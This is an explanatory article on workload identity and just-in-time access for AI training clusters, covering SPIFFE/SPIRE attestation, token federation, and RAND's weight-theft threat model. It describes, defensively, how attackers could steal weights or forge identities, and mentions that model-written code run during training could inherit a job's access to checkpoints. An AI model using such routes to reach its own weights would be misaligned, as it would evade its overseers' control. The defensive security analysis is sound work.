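# Workload identity and just-in-time access for AI training and inference infrastructure

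## What an AI cluster holds and who has access to it

Workload identity and just-in-time access control what can reach a computer system and for how long. Both are meant to reduce standing privilege, which is access that a person or program holds all the time, whether or not it is needed. A workload is any running piece of software, such as a training job or a data pipeline. Its identity is a name that other systems can verify from what the workload is and where it runs, so the workload needs no stored password. Just-in-time access gives a person, such as an engineer, extra privileges for a stated task and removes them when the allotted time runs out.

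Ordinary cloud companies use both workload identity and just-in-time access. AI developers have a further reason to use them, because their clusters hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

A cluster is a large set of machines that software manages as one. In an AI cluster, most of the machines carry GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of such training runs.

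### From raw data to a running model

Data pipelines collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and write the result to storage. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) notes that developers often scrape the raw data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they seldom have exclusive access to it. The cleaned dataset is more worth protecting, as is the ability to write to it, because anyone who can change the data can change what the model learns. The pipelines and the data engineers who maintain them have write access.

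Pretraining, the long first phase of learning, is one job spread over much of a cluster. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a job starts at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A researcher submits the job, and it waits in a queue until a scheduler assigns machines. Every machine then fetches a container image, a package with the program and most of the software it depends on, from a registry. At ByteDance the image is 25 to 40 gigabytes. The machine installs whatever the image lacks, starts monitoring processes, loads the last saved state of the model and opens the training data. One job in the study ran on 1,440 machines. Nearly every step is a request to another system, made without a person at the machine to type a password.

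The saved state is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Training jobs write checkpoints regularly because hardware breaks. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and a single failed GPU can halt the whole job. Engineers also return to an older checkpoint when training goes wrong for no clear reason. The store therefore fills with near-complete models. A checkpoint from the last week of a run is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and RAND lists leftover training checkpoints among the copies a company may not know it has.

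After pretraining, several teams take the same base model, try different ways of refining it, and drop the methods that show no quick gain. Contractors at outside vendors label data and rate answers, which gives them some access too. A few of them obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used it outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Evaluation jobs load the weights and test what the model can do.

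Some of that testing needs special versions of the model. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that companies keep in-house, including models without safeguards, models with extra training in dangerous skills, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. Each is another set of weights, and some may be more dangerous than the models the companies sell. Companies also build models purely for internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models, and these are workloads with their own access.

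Inference means running the finished model. Servers hold the weights in memory and answer requests that arrive through an API, the interface that other programs use. Customers send text and get text back without having access to the weights. The engineers who maintain the servers may have access, as may whoever administers the underlying machines, often a cloud provider. RAND lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself.

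### The vocabulary of access

Authentication verifies who or what is making a request. When a training process requests a file from the checkpoint store, the store checks the process's credential, which can be a key, a token, a certificate or anything else that proves an identity or a right. Authorization then determines what that identity may do. The store might let the process read old checkpoints and write new ones, but not delete any.

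Writing such rules separately for each identity would take too long, so companies define roles, which are named bundles of permissions. An "evaluation job" role could cover reading finished checkpoints and writing test scores. Least privilege is the principle that each identity gets only the permissions its work needs. An evaluation job that can also overwrite checkpoints violates it. RAND's lowest security level includes a coarse version of least privilege, with a small number of predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT. Under this version, a company can still claim to apply least privilege even if its engineering role gives every engineer read access to the weights.

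Kubernetes schedules workloads on many of these clusters. It picks machines for a job, starts the containers on them and detects when a machine fails. Administrator access to it is sensitive because an administrator can usually start a job under another job's identity and read whatever that job can read. RAND mentions hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, that left Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password.

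Standing privilege is easiest to see when access outlasts the need for it. For example, a researcher who needed to read the base model for a two-week experiment in March may still be able to read it in November. Workloads have standing privilege too. An evaluation service that runs tests for an hour a day may have a key that opens the checkpoint store at any time.

### Why standing privilege matters more here

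Model weights concentrate the value of a whole research programme in one set of files, whereas a customer database is usually one of many and goes stale. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only to pay for inference, which is cheap, and to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The company cannot change the weights after a theft as it would change a password.

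Frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND assumes that this size makes copying easier to notice. But RAND advises treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the real one, because versions that keep only 4 bits per weight still perform decently, and for some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. Size is hardly an obstacle inside the cluster. The 1,440-machine job at ByteDance resumed from its checkpoint in 3 minutes and 13 seconds because the storage is designed to deliver weights quickly.

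Suppose 200 researchers hold standing read access to a model. Their logins, if stolen, would give access to the weights for a total of 33,600 person-hours each week. If each researcher needs only five hours a week, just-in-time access cuts the total to 1,000, a reduction of 97 percent. This helps a lot against an attacker who has to use whatever login they happen to steal. But expiry alone may not prevent theft, because any one of the remaining hours may be long enough to copy the model unless something else restricts what the session can read or send out.

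Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed wanted access to model weights cut to something like the low tens of people, and thought the weights could not be secure otherwise. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Most uses of a model do not require reading the full weights, but popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) provide full access to them. Needs also change from week to week as teams pick up and drop ideas. Li and colleagues recorded more than 28,000 training jobs on one ByteDance cluster in a single week. Anthropic has built prototypes of its key workflows under extreme security practices, including work towards running them cut off from outside networks, partly to learn how much these practices would reduce productivity.

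Long jobs tempt operators to put one long-lived key in the job's configuration. A 54-day run lasts 1,296 hours, so a job whose credentials expire hourly must renew them about 1,300 times without failure. Having a person approve every job startup isn't practical either. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, about one every 48 minutes, and ten of them were for debugging. Software needs a way to obtain fresh credentials automatically, and human approval makes sense mainly for requests made by people.

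A list of who has access may need to include people who can request it. The LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* quotes an earlier Anthropic safety policy that grouped insiders by their access to systems that process weights. "Basic" insiders had neither persistent nor time-limited access, while the "sophisticated" group included anyone with persistent access and anyone who "can request time-limited access". This is only one definition, but the grouping makes sense because an employee who can get approval at any time remains a possible thief, even on days when they hold no privilege.

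*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and should read: "The grouping has a clear logic: an employee who can get approval at any time remains a possible thief, even on days when they hold no privilege."*

### Attackers, attack vectors and security levels

Most later discussion of these threats uses the framework from RAND's 2024 report: a list of ways to steal weights, a scale of attackers, and a matching scale of defences. Experts scored how feasible each kind of theft is for each class of attacker, assuming the victim is an average technology company with only basic security.

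| Attacker class | Comparable to, at most | Budget up to | Typical actors | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
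| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

A system at a given level can likely stop the class of operations listed beside it. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The threat model first includes insiders at SL3, so limits on employees' own access start to matter at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 today, which is one commentator's estimate.

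The list of ways to commit theft has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The categories are running unauthorized code (4 vectors), compromising existing credentials (4), undermining the access control system (4), bypassing the security system altogether (3), AI-specific attacks (5), nontrivial access to data or networks (3), physical access (7), supply chain attacks (3) and human intelligence (5). Eleven of the 38 vectors directly concern credentials and access control.

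Four of those use credentials the company issued. Attackers trick an employee into giving one up, guess or crack a password, find an exposed credential, or use a first foothold to collect more credentials and raise their privileges. Exposure is common. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, contain an unprotected secret. Short-lived credentials help most with exposure, because a token is useless to anyone who finds it after it expires.

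Workload identity and just-in-time access help much less when the access control system itself is the target. Breaking the underlying cryptography is rare and requires substantial resources. According to RAND, attackers more often compromise the authority that issues credentials and then make new ones at will, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they forged Microsoft cloud tokens. This category of attack also includes deliberate backdoors and software bugs. A company that replaces thousands of stored keys with short-lived credentials has fewer secrets to lose, but it depends heavily on the issuer, the service that signs them.

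People can also get around access controls if a company misconfigures a system, forgets an extra copy of the weights, or leaves open a second way in, such as an old login method or an emergency access path. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with broader permissions than intended.

Identity controls do little against many of the other 27 vectors, such as an armed break-in. Bribery is a partial exception, since a bribed employee can hand over only what they can reach. The experts disagreed widely about spies, physical attacks and the most capable states, but relatively little about the digital categories, including all three that concern access. The digital categories are therefore among the firmer parts of the framework. The framework covers only theft of weights, so its 38 vectors leave out poisoning of training data and the risk from a pipeline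 with too much write access.

### Assets with no single location

A company can confine its model weights to files on a few servers, but it can't confine the methods behind them in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 framework to "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A training recipe can exist at once as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk.

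A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from a stolen method. With those, the thief can use the method to improve one model after another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors, six of them new and specific to insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of people in conversation. Their experts rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as usable by even the weakest class of attacker, because exploiting a defender's mistakes takes little skill. Their main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, which divides research into areas and gives each person access only to the areas they need. Their scheme includes just-in-time privileged access at the third of its five levels.

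Expiring access only partly protects insights, though, because a researcher who loses access to a code repository when a project ends still knows what they learned there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a newer kind of leak, in which an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to an employee who has no permission to open it. The assistant's access therefore needs limits as much as the employee's does.

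## How a workload proves what it is

When a training job starts, it needs credentials to load its last checkpoint and its training data. Many companies keep these credentials in a vault, a service that stores passwords and keys and releases them to authorized programs. The job then needs a credential for the vault, which Vega (2020) calls "credential zero" in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. Storing this credential in a second vault does not solve the problem, because some secret must still be on the machine before the job starts.

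Engineers sometimes deliver that secret as an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program at startup. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, advises against this in production. Debugging and monitoring tools often copy environment variables, and a variable can't change while the program is running, so nobody can renew a key delivered this way during a long run.

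Attestation lets a job obtain its first credential without presenting a secret. Software already on the machine checks the job from outside, looking at details such as the account it runs under and the image its container started from. If these match a list that an administrator wrote beforehand, the job receives a short-lived credential. The machine must still prove its own identity, usually through a signature from the cloud provider or a key inside a chip. The company doesn't have to give either of these to its jobs.

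### SPIFFE and SPIRE, step by step

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, maintained by a project of the same name. It took ideas from in-house systems at Google, Facebook and Netflix. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, according to *AIP* (2026), a paper that proposes a separate identity protocol for AI agents. SPIRE is the reference implementation, and several other products implement all or part of the standard.

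A company first sets up a trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities trace back to one signing authority. Vega recommends separate trust domains for environments with different security practices, such as testing and production. An AI developer could put its research cluster and its customer-facing servers in separate trust domains, so that an attacker who took over the research cluster's signing authority could not create identities for the customer-facing servers.

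Every workload in the domain has a SPIFFE ID, a name written like a web address. For a pretraining run it might be:

```
spiffe://train.example.org/team/pretraining/job/run-117
```

Here `train.example.org` is the trust domain. SPIFFE leaves the meaning of the rest of the ID to the administrator, who could instead use a random string and keep the details in a database. The ID is not secret. Anyone can type it, so it proves a workload's identity only inside a document that the domain's issuer has signed.

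SPIRE consists of a server, which is the issuer, and a small program called a SPIRE agent (unrelated to AI agents) on every machine. Attestation happens in two rounds, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*.

Node attestation comes first and identifies the machine. On Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE agent obtains a signed document that identifies the virtual machine and sends it to the server. The server checks the document with Amazon and can look up further facts, such as the machine's tags. It then gives the agent its own identity. On a company's own hardware, the evidence may be a key in a security chip or a join token, a one-time password that an administrator supplies when installing the agent. A join token is still a first secret, but it expires as soon as the agent has used it.

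The server also needs to know which jobs may run on that machine and under what names. Administrators, or software acting for them, put this into registration entries. An entry for the run above could look like this, with the image hash shortened:

```
SPIFFE ID      : spiffe://train.example.org/team/pretraining/job/run-117
Parent ID      : spiffe://train.example.org/nodes/gpu-pool-a
X509-SVID TTL  : 3600
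Selector       : k8s:ns:pretraining
Selector       : k8s:sa:run-117
Selector       : k8s:container-image:registry.local/trainer@sha256:5b1e...
```

The job will receive an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which is a signed credential. The TTL line limits the credential's life to 3,600 seconds. The parent ID restricts where the job may run. Here it names a pool of GPU machines, which a separate entry defines using facts from node attestation.

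The selectors are properties that the job must have. This job must run in the `pretraining` namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster), under the service account `run-117` (a name that Kubernetes attaches to workloads), from one exact image. A job must match every selector, according to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, so an entry with fewer selectors can admit more jobs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a sample entry that admits anything in the default namespace under the default service account, which Kubernetes assigns when nobody has chosen one.

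The server sends each SPIRE agent only the entries that apply to its machine. The agent creates a key pair for each entry, gets a signed certificate from the server, and keeps the keys and certificate ready.

Workload attestation begins when the job calls the SPIRE agent through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives the agent the caller's process number. The agent uses that number to find the process's user account and container. It gets the namespace, service account and image from the kubelet, the program that runs Kubernetes on each machine. If these details match an entry, the agent returns the signed document. Otherwise it refuses, and the job can retry after a delay in case its entry has not reached the machine yet.

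One of the document's two formats is an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use. Each certificate has a matching private key. When two workloads connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it. SPIRE replaces the certificate and key before the certificate expires, by default an hour after it is issued.

A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a short signed text containing the SPIFFE ID, the intended recipient and an expiry time. Presenting it doesn't require a key, so anyone who intercepts it can use it with that recipient until it expires. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* recommends lifetimes from seconds to a few minutes, and a sample token from Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho lasts five minutes. Vega advises using X.509 whenever possible. JWTs are useful where a proxy sits between the two workloads, and a job can also exchange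 one for a cloud provider's credential.

SPIFFE is working on a third format, the WIT-SVID, which adds a public key to the token and requires the sender to prove that it holds the matching private key. The specification is still at the project's "incubating" stage. *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, a critique by an engineer at Teleport, which sells its own identity product, notes that a 2023 proposal to bind JWTs to keys had still not been adopted.

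### How strong the evidence is

SPIRE can use several kinds of evidence, and other software can add more. The kinds differ in what they prove and in who can get around them.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who can fake or misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud instance metadata | The request comes from a particular virtual machine in a particular account | The cloud provider; often any process on the machine that can reach the metadata service |
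| Kubernetes service account | Kubernetes started the workload under this name | Cluster administrators; anyone with permission to start workloads under that account; an attacker who controls the machine |
| Image hash | The container started from exactly these files | An attacker who controls the machine; anyone who can change code that the job loads later |
| TPM chip | The machine holds a particular key and, with boot records, loaded approved software | Attackers who can break the chip; an attacker who controls the running machine can use the chip without faking anything |
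| Confidential-computing measurement | The processor started an isolated environment with exactly these initial contents | The chip maker; attackers who exploit a hardware flaw |

Cloud metadata identifies a machine, so it suits node attestation but can't distinguish two jobs on the same machine. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that if a service grants identities by machine address alone, any process on that machine can obtain them.

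A service account is more specific, but it only records a decision by Kubernetes, and anyone with the right permission can trigger that decision. The tokens Kubernetes issues as proof can also last a long time, and the draft's sample token is valid for 365 days. Kubernetes can tie a token to the workload's lifetime, but a recipient that checks only the signature, without querying Kubernetes, won't detect that the workload is gone.

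An image hash is better evidence than an image name, because someone can attach the same name to different contents. The hash depends on the contents and stays the same when an administrator copies or renames the image, according to *Docker Workload Attestor*, documentation from the workload identity vendor SPIRL. In AI clusters the hash may prove less, because it doesn't cover the missing software that ByteDance's training jobs install after the container starts, or a training script that a researcher keeps on shared storage to avoid rebuilding a 25-gigabyte image for every edit.

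It also doesn't show who built the image. Signatures can show this, but SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* includes signature checks only if the customer turns them on. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a similar gap in the company's own AI agent software, which verified each agent at runtime but not the process that built it.

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a chip that holds a private key and does not release it. A machine can use this key to prove its identity, but it can still do so after an attacker has taken it over. The TPM can also sign a record of the software loaded at boot, which makes tampering with the operating system easier to detect. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes Keylime, an open-source tool that uses TPMs to check machines at boot and while they run. An experimental plugin makes SPIRE issue identities only on machines that pass these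 checks.

Confidential computing isolates a virtual machine so that even the host's administrator should not be able to read its memory. The processor computes a hash of the machine's initial contents and signs it. Of the five kinds of evidence, this one offers the best protection against someone who controls the host. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes tying this hash to an AI agent's access token, alongside its SPIFFE identity, so that a process on a compromised host can't reuse the token. Nobody has yet tested this design on production hardware. According to Sharma, each attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, so the design reuses the result for a period, 60 seconds in the example. The attestation delay would hardly matter to a training job that takes minutes to start.

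SPIFFE advises combining independent kinds of evidence. The three selectors in the sample entry work as three checks against a colleague who starts a job in the wrong namespace, but they are closer to one check against an attacker with root access, meaning full control of the machine. The SPIRE agent gets all three facts from software on that machine, which such an attacker controls. In 2020 the agent did not verify by default that it was talking to the real kubelet, and Vega suggested that operators turn this verification on.

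### One job on thousands of machines

A company can give an identity to a cluster, a team, a job or a single worker process. If the whole cluster shares one identity, any job can read whatever the most privileged job can read, so the company keeps most of the standing privilege even though it no longer stores a password.

Team identities are easier to manage than job identities because teams change slowly, but if an ID names only the team, a two-day experiment has the same access as the team's main pretraining run. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) discusses shared systems for building and deploying software, where many teams' jobs run on the same machines, much as they do on a training cluster. Its example ID contains the platform, the team and the job's role.

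A job identity can limit `run-117` to its own checkpoint folder and the datasets it needs. It is also useful in a run that fails every three hours, because when a machine breaks, its replacement goes through attestation and receives the same SPIFFE ID without anyone copying a key to it.

The entries are hard to administer. ByteDance's 28,000 jobs a week amount to one every 22 seconds, too many for people to write entries by hand, so the scheduler has to create an entry for each job and delete it afterwards. But a scheduler that can do this can give any job any name, so it needs nearly as much protection as the SPIRE server. *AIP* also argues that issuing X.509 certificates takes too long for short-lived AI agents. The delay may matter for an agent that exists for a few seconds, but it matters much less for a training job.

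Giving each worker its own identity adds less, because all 1,440 machines in the ByteDance job load the same model. A thief with one worker's identity could still read almost as much from the checkpoint store as with a shared one. Separate identities would help an investigator trace a request to a machine, or an administrator cut one machine off. Issuing each machine a certificate every hour would take only one signature every 2.5 seconds, so signing capacity is not an obstacle. A WIT-SVID can include a serial number that distinguishes documents with the same SPIFFE ID, but two copies of a workload on one machine may share a document.

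For most training clusters, the job seems the right unit of identity. If a job's workers have different roles, that is a reason to give each role its own identity. In reinforcement learning, for example, some workers update the weights while others run test programs and don't need to read checkpoints. Including the team name in the ID makes access rules easier to write, but the name may go out of date. SPIFFE cautions against putting facts that change, such as an owner or a group membership, into identity documents, because the old version remains valid until it expires.

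Giving each workload its own identity achieves little if every machine can obtain all of the identities. A tutorial in ADMIN Magazine uses one generic parent ID for all machines, so each SPIRE agent receives the identities of every workload registered under that parent. If 100 jobs are registered under it, an attacker who controls one machine could obtain 100 identities. Large training jobs usually don't share machines, so each job's registration entry can name only the machines it runs on, provided that the scheduler fills in the parent ID after choosing them. A machine that serves several models at once will hold several identities whatever the administrator does.

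### Notebooks, schedulers and code from elsewhere

Attestation identifies a process, but that process may run code from many people. Slurm, a scheduler common on AI clusters, can run each job under its user's operating-system account. CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, distributes these accounts to the machines in a customer's cluster. SPIRE can use the account number as a selector, so two researchers' jobs on the same machine can have different identities.

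A shared notebook server, where researchers run code from a browser, may run everyone's code under one account. SPIRE then treats the server as a single workload, and any researcher using it can request its identity. If the server can read the base model, so can all its users. Giving each user a separate container and service account solves this.

A similar confusion arises when one program on each machine makes requests on behalf of many jobs. SPIFFE calls such a program a broker. A broker that uses the ordinary socket gets its own identity, not that of the job it is acting for. SPIFFE has drafted a separate interface where an approved broker can request the identity of a particular job. The broker must authenticate itself to this interface, and SPIFFE recommends a fixed list of permitted brokers. A broker on that list can act as any job it serves, so an attacker who takes over the broker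 gains the access of all those jobs.

Code written by a model is a harder case. When a model learns to program, the training system may run thousands of its attempts to see which ones work. If they run inside the training job's container, they may be able to call the same socket as the job and receive the same identity, including its access to the checkpoints. They can do this without exploiting a bug because the SPIRE agent treats them as part of the job.

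Trusted code can also expose an identity. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho tell developers to assume that flaws in an application can leak its credentials, for example when an attacker tricks a program into sending a request to a local address. SPIFFE requires a fixed header on every call to the socket, which blocks the simpler forms of this attack but doesn't stop code that can write its own headers.

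The simplest defence is to run untrusted code in a separate container without access to the socket, so that it has no identity. But containers share the host's kernel, so code that escapes from one may reach the identities of its neighbours. Teleport argues that software that chooses its own actions should run in its own virtual machine. Edera puts a separate SPIRE agent inside each isolated zone. Both companies sell this kind of isolation, but the case for it is still strong, because the SPIRE agent on a shared machine holds identities for more than one job.

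### What a valid identity leaves open

The SPIFFE standard forbids the socket on each machine from requiring a password, because a job would then need a secret before it could get its first credential, which is the credential-zero problem. SPIFFE recommends keeping the socket local to one machine and identifying callers without their cooperation. *Solving the bottom turtle*, SPIFFE's book about the standard, warns that any selector a workload can alter is insecure. An entry that relied on a label researchers set on their own jobs would therefore provide very little protection.

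Unit 42 demonstrated that an attacker with root access to a machine can obtain the identities of other workloads on it, though the team had not seen anyone do so in a real attack. According to SPIFFE's book, whoever compromises a SPIRE agent can get every identity it manages. Short expiry doesn't help much while the attacker remains on the machine, because the agent keeps renewing the identity documents.

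On a machine running one training job, the attacker gets only that job's identity. They may already have the part of the model in the machine's memory, but the identity could also give them access to the rest of the weights and every older checkpoint the job is allowed to read. Unit 42 recommends restricting root access and banning containers with host-level privileges.

Compromise of the SPIRE server is worse, because each server in a trust domain has keys that can sign any identity in that domain without a second party's approval. Someone who can change the server's database can also register their own workloads. SPIFFE recommends keeping the server on different hardware from the workloads, but its threat model assumes that the operators are trustworthy, which a company worried about insiders can't assume. The right to create registration entries is a standing privilege, and possibly the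 most powerful one in the cluster, because an employee who has it could give their own process the name `run-117` and read whatever the real run can read.

SPIFFE also covers only authentication. Vega lists authorization among the project's non-goals, so the checkpoint store or a separate policy engine must decide what `run-117` may do. With SPIRE, the evaluation service that runs tests for an hour a day no longer stores a key to the checkpoint store, but it can obtain a fresh certificate at any hour as long as its registration entry exists. To remove the other 23 hours of access, the company would have to delete the entry between runs or have the store refuse requests outside the scheduled hour.

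## How an identity becomes a short-lived credential

A SPIFFE document proves a job's name only to systems that trust the company's issuer, and many services a job needs have their own accounts and credentials. Cloud storage takes the cloud provider's credentials, and a commercial API usually takes a key. Federation removes the need to store that key. An administrator configures the service to trust an outside issuer, and the service then exchanges that issuer's tokens for short-lived credentials of its own.

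### One exchange from start to finish

OpenAI introduced such a scheme for customers of its API. It controls who can use the models, not who can read their weights, but a job can get access to a cloud checkpoint store in much the same way. Suppose another AI developer has a data pipeline that sends documents to an OpenAI model for labelling. The pipeline asks the SPIRE agent on its machine for a JWT intended for OpenAI. Decoded, the token's contents might be:

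```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.train.example.org",
  "sub": "spiffe://train.example.org/team/data/role/labelling/job/42",
  "aud": ["openai-labelling"],
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The last two fields count seconds since the start of 1970. This token is valid for five minutes from noon UTC on 5 December 2026, the same lifetime as the sample in OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE*.

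| Field | Meaning | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer that signed the token | A match with the issuer the administrator registered |
| `sub` | The subject, here the job's SPIFFE ID | A match with the administrator's rule for the requested account |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the intended recipient | A match with the registered audience |
| `iat` | The time of issue | Presence in the token |
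| `exp` | The expiry time | A time that has not passed |

The pipeline sends this token to OpenAI with two identifiers, one for the registered issuer and one for the requested service account, which is an account for software. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, OpenAI reads the name of the signing key from the token's header, finds the matching public key, verifies the signature and then checks the fields. If a check fails, the pipeline gets an error and no credential.

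A genuine token must also match a mapping, the administrator's rule linking outside identities to one service account. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, exactly one active mapping must match. The mapping can limit the credential to certain permissions, such as sending requests to models. If the administrator leaves the permissions blank, the credential can do whatever the service account can do. The pipeline cannot get more permissions by asking for them in the request.

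OpenAI then returns an access token, abridged here:

```
{
  "access_token": "eyJ...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 299,
  "expires_at": 1796472300,
  "scope": "api.model.request"
}
```

The pipeline includes the access token in each API request. OpenAI's access tokens last at most one hour and expire no later than the token the workload exchanged for them. This one was issued one second after noon and expires with the SPIFFE token 299 seconds later. OpenAI provides no refresh token, which is a separate credential for getting new access tokens, so the pipeline must get another SPIFFE token and repeat the exchange to keep its access. If an administrator deletes the pipeline's registration entry, it soon loses access because it can't get another SPIFFE token.

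The scheme doesn't remove every stored key. OpenAI's administrative API refuses these tokens and still requires an admin key.

### Audiences and mappings

The pipeline might also send a SPIFFE token to an internal logging service. That token's signature and subject are genuine, so if OpenAI ignored the audience, anyone who broke into the logging service could exchange the token for access to the pipeline's OpenAI account. A break-in at any service that a job contacts would then put the job's access to the others at risk.

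A token with several audiences creates the same problem among the services it lists. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho therefore recommend one audience per token. AWS, Amazon's cloud, allows up to ten audiences in the tokens it issues for outside services and tells the receiving service to verify the audience field.

A broad mapping lets the wrong job in with its own valid token. OpenAI accepts a wildcard at the end of a mapping value, so `spiffe://train.example.org/team/data/*` admits every job the data team runs. Short expiry helps little, because any of those jobs can get a fresh token at any time.

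Exact matching is safer but doesn't scale to individual jobs. An organisation can register up to 50 issuers with 50 mappings each, or 2,500 in total, while the ByteDance cluster ran 28,000 jobs in a week. Matching by role is more practical. Because the wildcard must come last, the role should come before the job number in the SPIFFE ID. A mapping that ends in `/role/labelling/job/*` then admits only labelling jobs.

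When customers share an issuer address, one customer can potentially impersonate another's workload. Google Cloud's *Use workload identity federation to let customers access their cloud resources* describes an attacker who creates a workload with the same name as a victim's, under a different customer account. If both accounts share an issuer address, the tokens may look alike to the recipient. A company that rents GPUs to several AI developers could create this problem, and can prevent it by using a separate issuer address for each customer.

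Reused names can also be a problem within one company. If a mapping still accepts `run-117` after that run has ended, anyone who can give a new job that name can get the old run's access. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using workload identity federation* recommends matching on attributes that nobody can change or reuse.

### Kubernetes tokens and cloud roles

A cluster without SPIRE can use Kubernetes' own tokens as the starting identity. An administrator adds a token request to the definition of a pod, the group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* gives an example that requests a token with the audience `vault` and a lifetime of two hours. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the pod and replaces it after 80 percent of its lifetime, or 96 minutes in this example. The program must reread the file to get the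 new token.

Kubernetes also gives each pod a default token for its API server, the service that controls the cluster, unless an administrator opts out. The 365-day sample token is intended for this server. It lasts that long because of a setting that extends automatically mounted tokens to as much as a year, even if the administrator has set a lower maximum. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* page lists the setting as on by default, and it is meant to keep older programs working during the move to expiring tokens. In a configuration check for Kubernetes, the security company Tenable recommends turning it off because a stolen token could remain valid for so long.

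A job can exchange a Kubernetes or SPIFFE token for cloud credentials. In Avirneni's example, a deployment job presents its SPIFFE token to AWS, where a policy lets only that job's exact SPIFFE ID use a particular role. AWS issues credentials that last one hour by default. The job can request any duration from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between one and 12 hours.

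Even the 15-minute minimum outlasts a five-minute SPIFFE token. A thief who exchanges a stolen token just before it expires could get up to 12 hours of access to a checkpoint store. Under OpenAI's rule, that access would end seconds later, when the original token expired.

### Recording who acts for whom

OpenAI's request format comes from OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a general way to exchange one token for another, which may be for a different recipient or carry fewer permissions. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho advise against using it for ordinary workload federation, because other OAuth standards cover that case and mixing methods makes systems harder to connect. But RFC 8693 also has fields for recording that one party is acting for another.

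For example, a researcher named Ana might ask an evaluation service to test a checkpoint. The service could exchange her token for one that the checkpoint store accepts:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
  "aud": "https://checkpoints.example.org",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://train.example.org/service/evaluation"
  }
}
```

The `act` field names the evaluation service as the actor. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. In impersonation, the token names only Ana, and the store can't tell her requests from the service's. With delegation, a rule can let Ana have a checkpoint tested but not download it herself. Her original token can also include a `may_act` field naming the service as a permitted actor, and the issuer can check that field before making the exchange.

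If the request first passed through a notebook server, a second `act` field inside the first can record that. But under the standard, earlier actors are for information only and must not affect access decisions. A store that follows it can't refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted notebook server handled it.

The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors across several exchanges, and proposes some. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record AI agents and other workloads that act for people.

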